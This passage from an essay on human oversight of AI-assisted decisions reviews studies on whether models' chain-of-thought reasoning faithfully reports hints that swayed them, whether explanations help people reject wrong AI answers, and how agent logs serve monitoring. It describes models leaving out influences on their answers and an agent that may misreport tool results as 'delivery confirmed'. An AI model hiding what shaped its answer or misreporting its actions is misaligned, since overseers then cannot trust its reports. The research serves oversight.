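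Anthony also proposes that status can affect whether people try to understand the assumptions in their tools. For example, a junior analyst might not question the growth rate built into a valuation model if she thinks asking would make her look inexperienced. Whoever chose that rate then has some real authority over the valuation, even if anyone at the bank could open the file and change the rate.

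### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Many newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. Researchers call this text faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. They can test this by adding a hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful text would mention the hint.

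Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tried this on 12 models with 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. When the hint was someone else's suggestion, the average was only 53.9%. The purchasing manager's remark about the sales representative could work much the same way.

An earlier test by Chen and colleagues found lower rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Newer models may be more faithful, but the figures also depend on how the responses are classified. Young reports that three methods applied to the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

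Users often don't see the full reasoning. In a keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though answers may also omit it because they are shorter. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the reasoning instead of the original text.

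Written reasoning is still useful in some cases. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can go on writing reasons long after their answer is settled, but also that their reasoning tends to be faithful when good performance depends on it. If so, a worked calculation of what each supplier would cost over three years probably reveals more about how the assistant reached its result than a paragraph on why one supplier is "a good fit".

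### Do written reasons help people say no?

The reasons a system gives can help a manager even if they didn't determine its result, as long as she can check them. If the memo cites a supplier's 98% on-time delivery rate, she can look up the figure. But a convincing reason that she can't check may only make the recommendation harder to refuse.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments, most of which involved prediction tools, and found that adding an explanation made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Results with language models are more varied.

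Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates eight difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from an AI. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants generally couldn't solve the problems themselves, but earned a bonus for judging correctly whether the AI was right. The researchers assigned 25 people to each version of the test. The paper's figures for precision and recall imply the following acceptance rates:

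| What participants saw besides the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their results are somewhat more favorable to the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only two, though it did not help people reject wrong answers. Arguments on both sides may have helped a little, but there were so few participants that the fall from 53% to 47% could easily be due to chance.

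Explanations were more useful in an experiment by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that got six in ten right. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw a language model's explanation got 72.5%. The second group agreed with more of the AI's correct answers (89%, compared with 63%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (48%, compared with 28%).

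The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles. In one test, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the answer. The explanation left their accuracy about the same but made them more confident.

A likely reason for the difference is that people could compare an explanation of a logic question with the text in front of them, much as the chest radiologists compared a circle with the scan. An explanation of a visual pattern is harder to match to the picture. The LSAT result comes from only 20 people per group, and even those who saw explanations failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

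Many decisions at work are harder to check than a logic question. In the field experiment with early-stage innovations, written reasons made evaluators rely more on the AI. A proposal for something new offers little evidence to check those reasons against. A supplier's past deliveries are easier to check than a prediction that it will be a good partner.

Warnings alone don't solve this problem. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer questions alone and again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that left out the final answer. These measures reduced reliance on bad advice, but they generally also made people use good advice less. Sources that readers can check seem more promising. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased reliance on both right and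 wrong answers, whereas verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

### Does opacity give the system more authority?

Opacity should shift real authority to the system if it leaves the approver poorly informed, but she may have other information. The hospital's radiologists had already made a diagnosis when they saw the tool's result, so the tool's opacity gave them a reason to set the result aside. A purchasing manager who starts from a memo may have no view of her own, and a memo full of reasons could influence her more than a score alone would.

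Greater opacity therefore doesn't reliably move authority to the system. Whether people have their own basis for a judgement and enough time to use it seems to matter more. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical AI should let practitioners understand how it reached a recommendation so that they can engage with it critically. The chest radiologists did engage critically without any explanation, though one might have saved them time.

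The radiologists' tools each did one narrow task, so how radiologists responded to them may not be a good guide to how people treat broader systems. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose company makes an AI system that detects many conditions at once, told Radiology Today that such models might "completely change this equation". His company would benefit if that were true, but he is right that most of the evidence on people's biases comes from narrow tools.

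Undisclosed AI use also affects authority. If the purchasing manager thinks her buyer wrote the memo, she may approve it because she trusts his judgement, even though the assistant chose the supplier. She also won't know to ask which suppliers the assistant left out. But telling her about the AI may not make her check more carefully, since telling managers made no clear difference in Wiles and colleagues' experiment.

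### Long records that few people read

An agent can leave a much fuller record than a prediction tool, including the files it opened, the commands it ran and the reasons it gave. Mitchell and colleagues describe these records as dense, long and spread across components that can change or disappear. They add that a simple question, such as why an agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice. Few of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions, so many users may never try to find out.

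Suppose the furniture maker's agent pays the hinge supplier €18,400 and leaves a 200-line log. The bank's record is good evidence that the payment happened. The agent's log entry "delivery confirmed" is much weaker evidence that the hinges arrived, because agents can misreport what their tools returned. The financial controller would learn more by comparing the payment with the delivery note than by reading the agent's account of its reasoning.

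The log can still help the controller find out what went wrong if the hinges never arrive. In Fama and Jensen's terms, it supports monitoring, but it gives the purchasing manager no say over a payment already made. To give her that say, the company would do better to show her the invoice, the order and the delivery note before the agent pays than to give her all 200 lines of the log afterwards.
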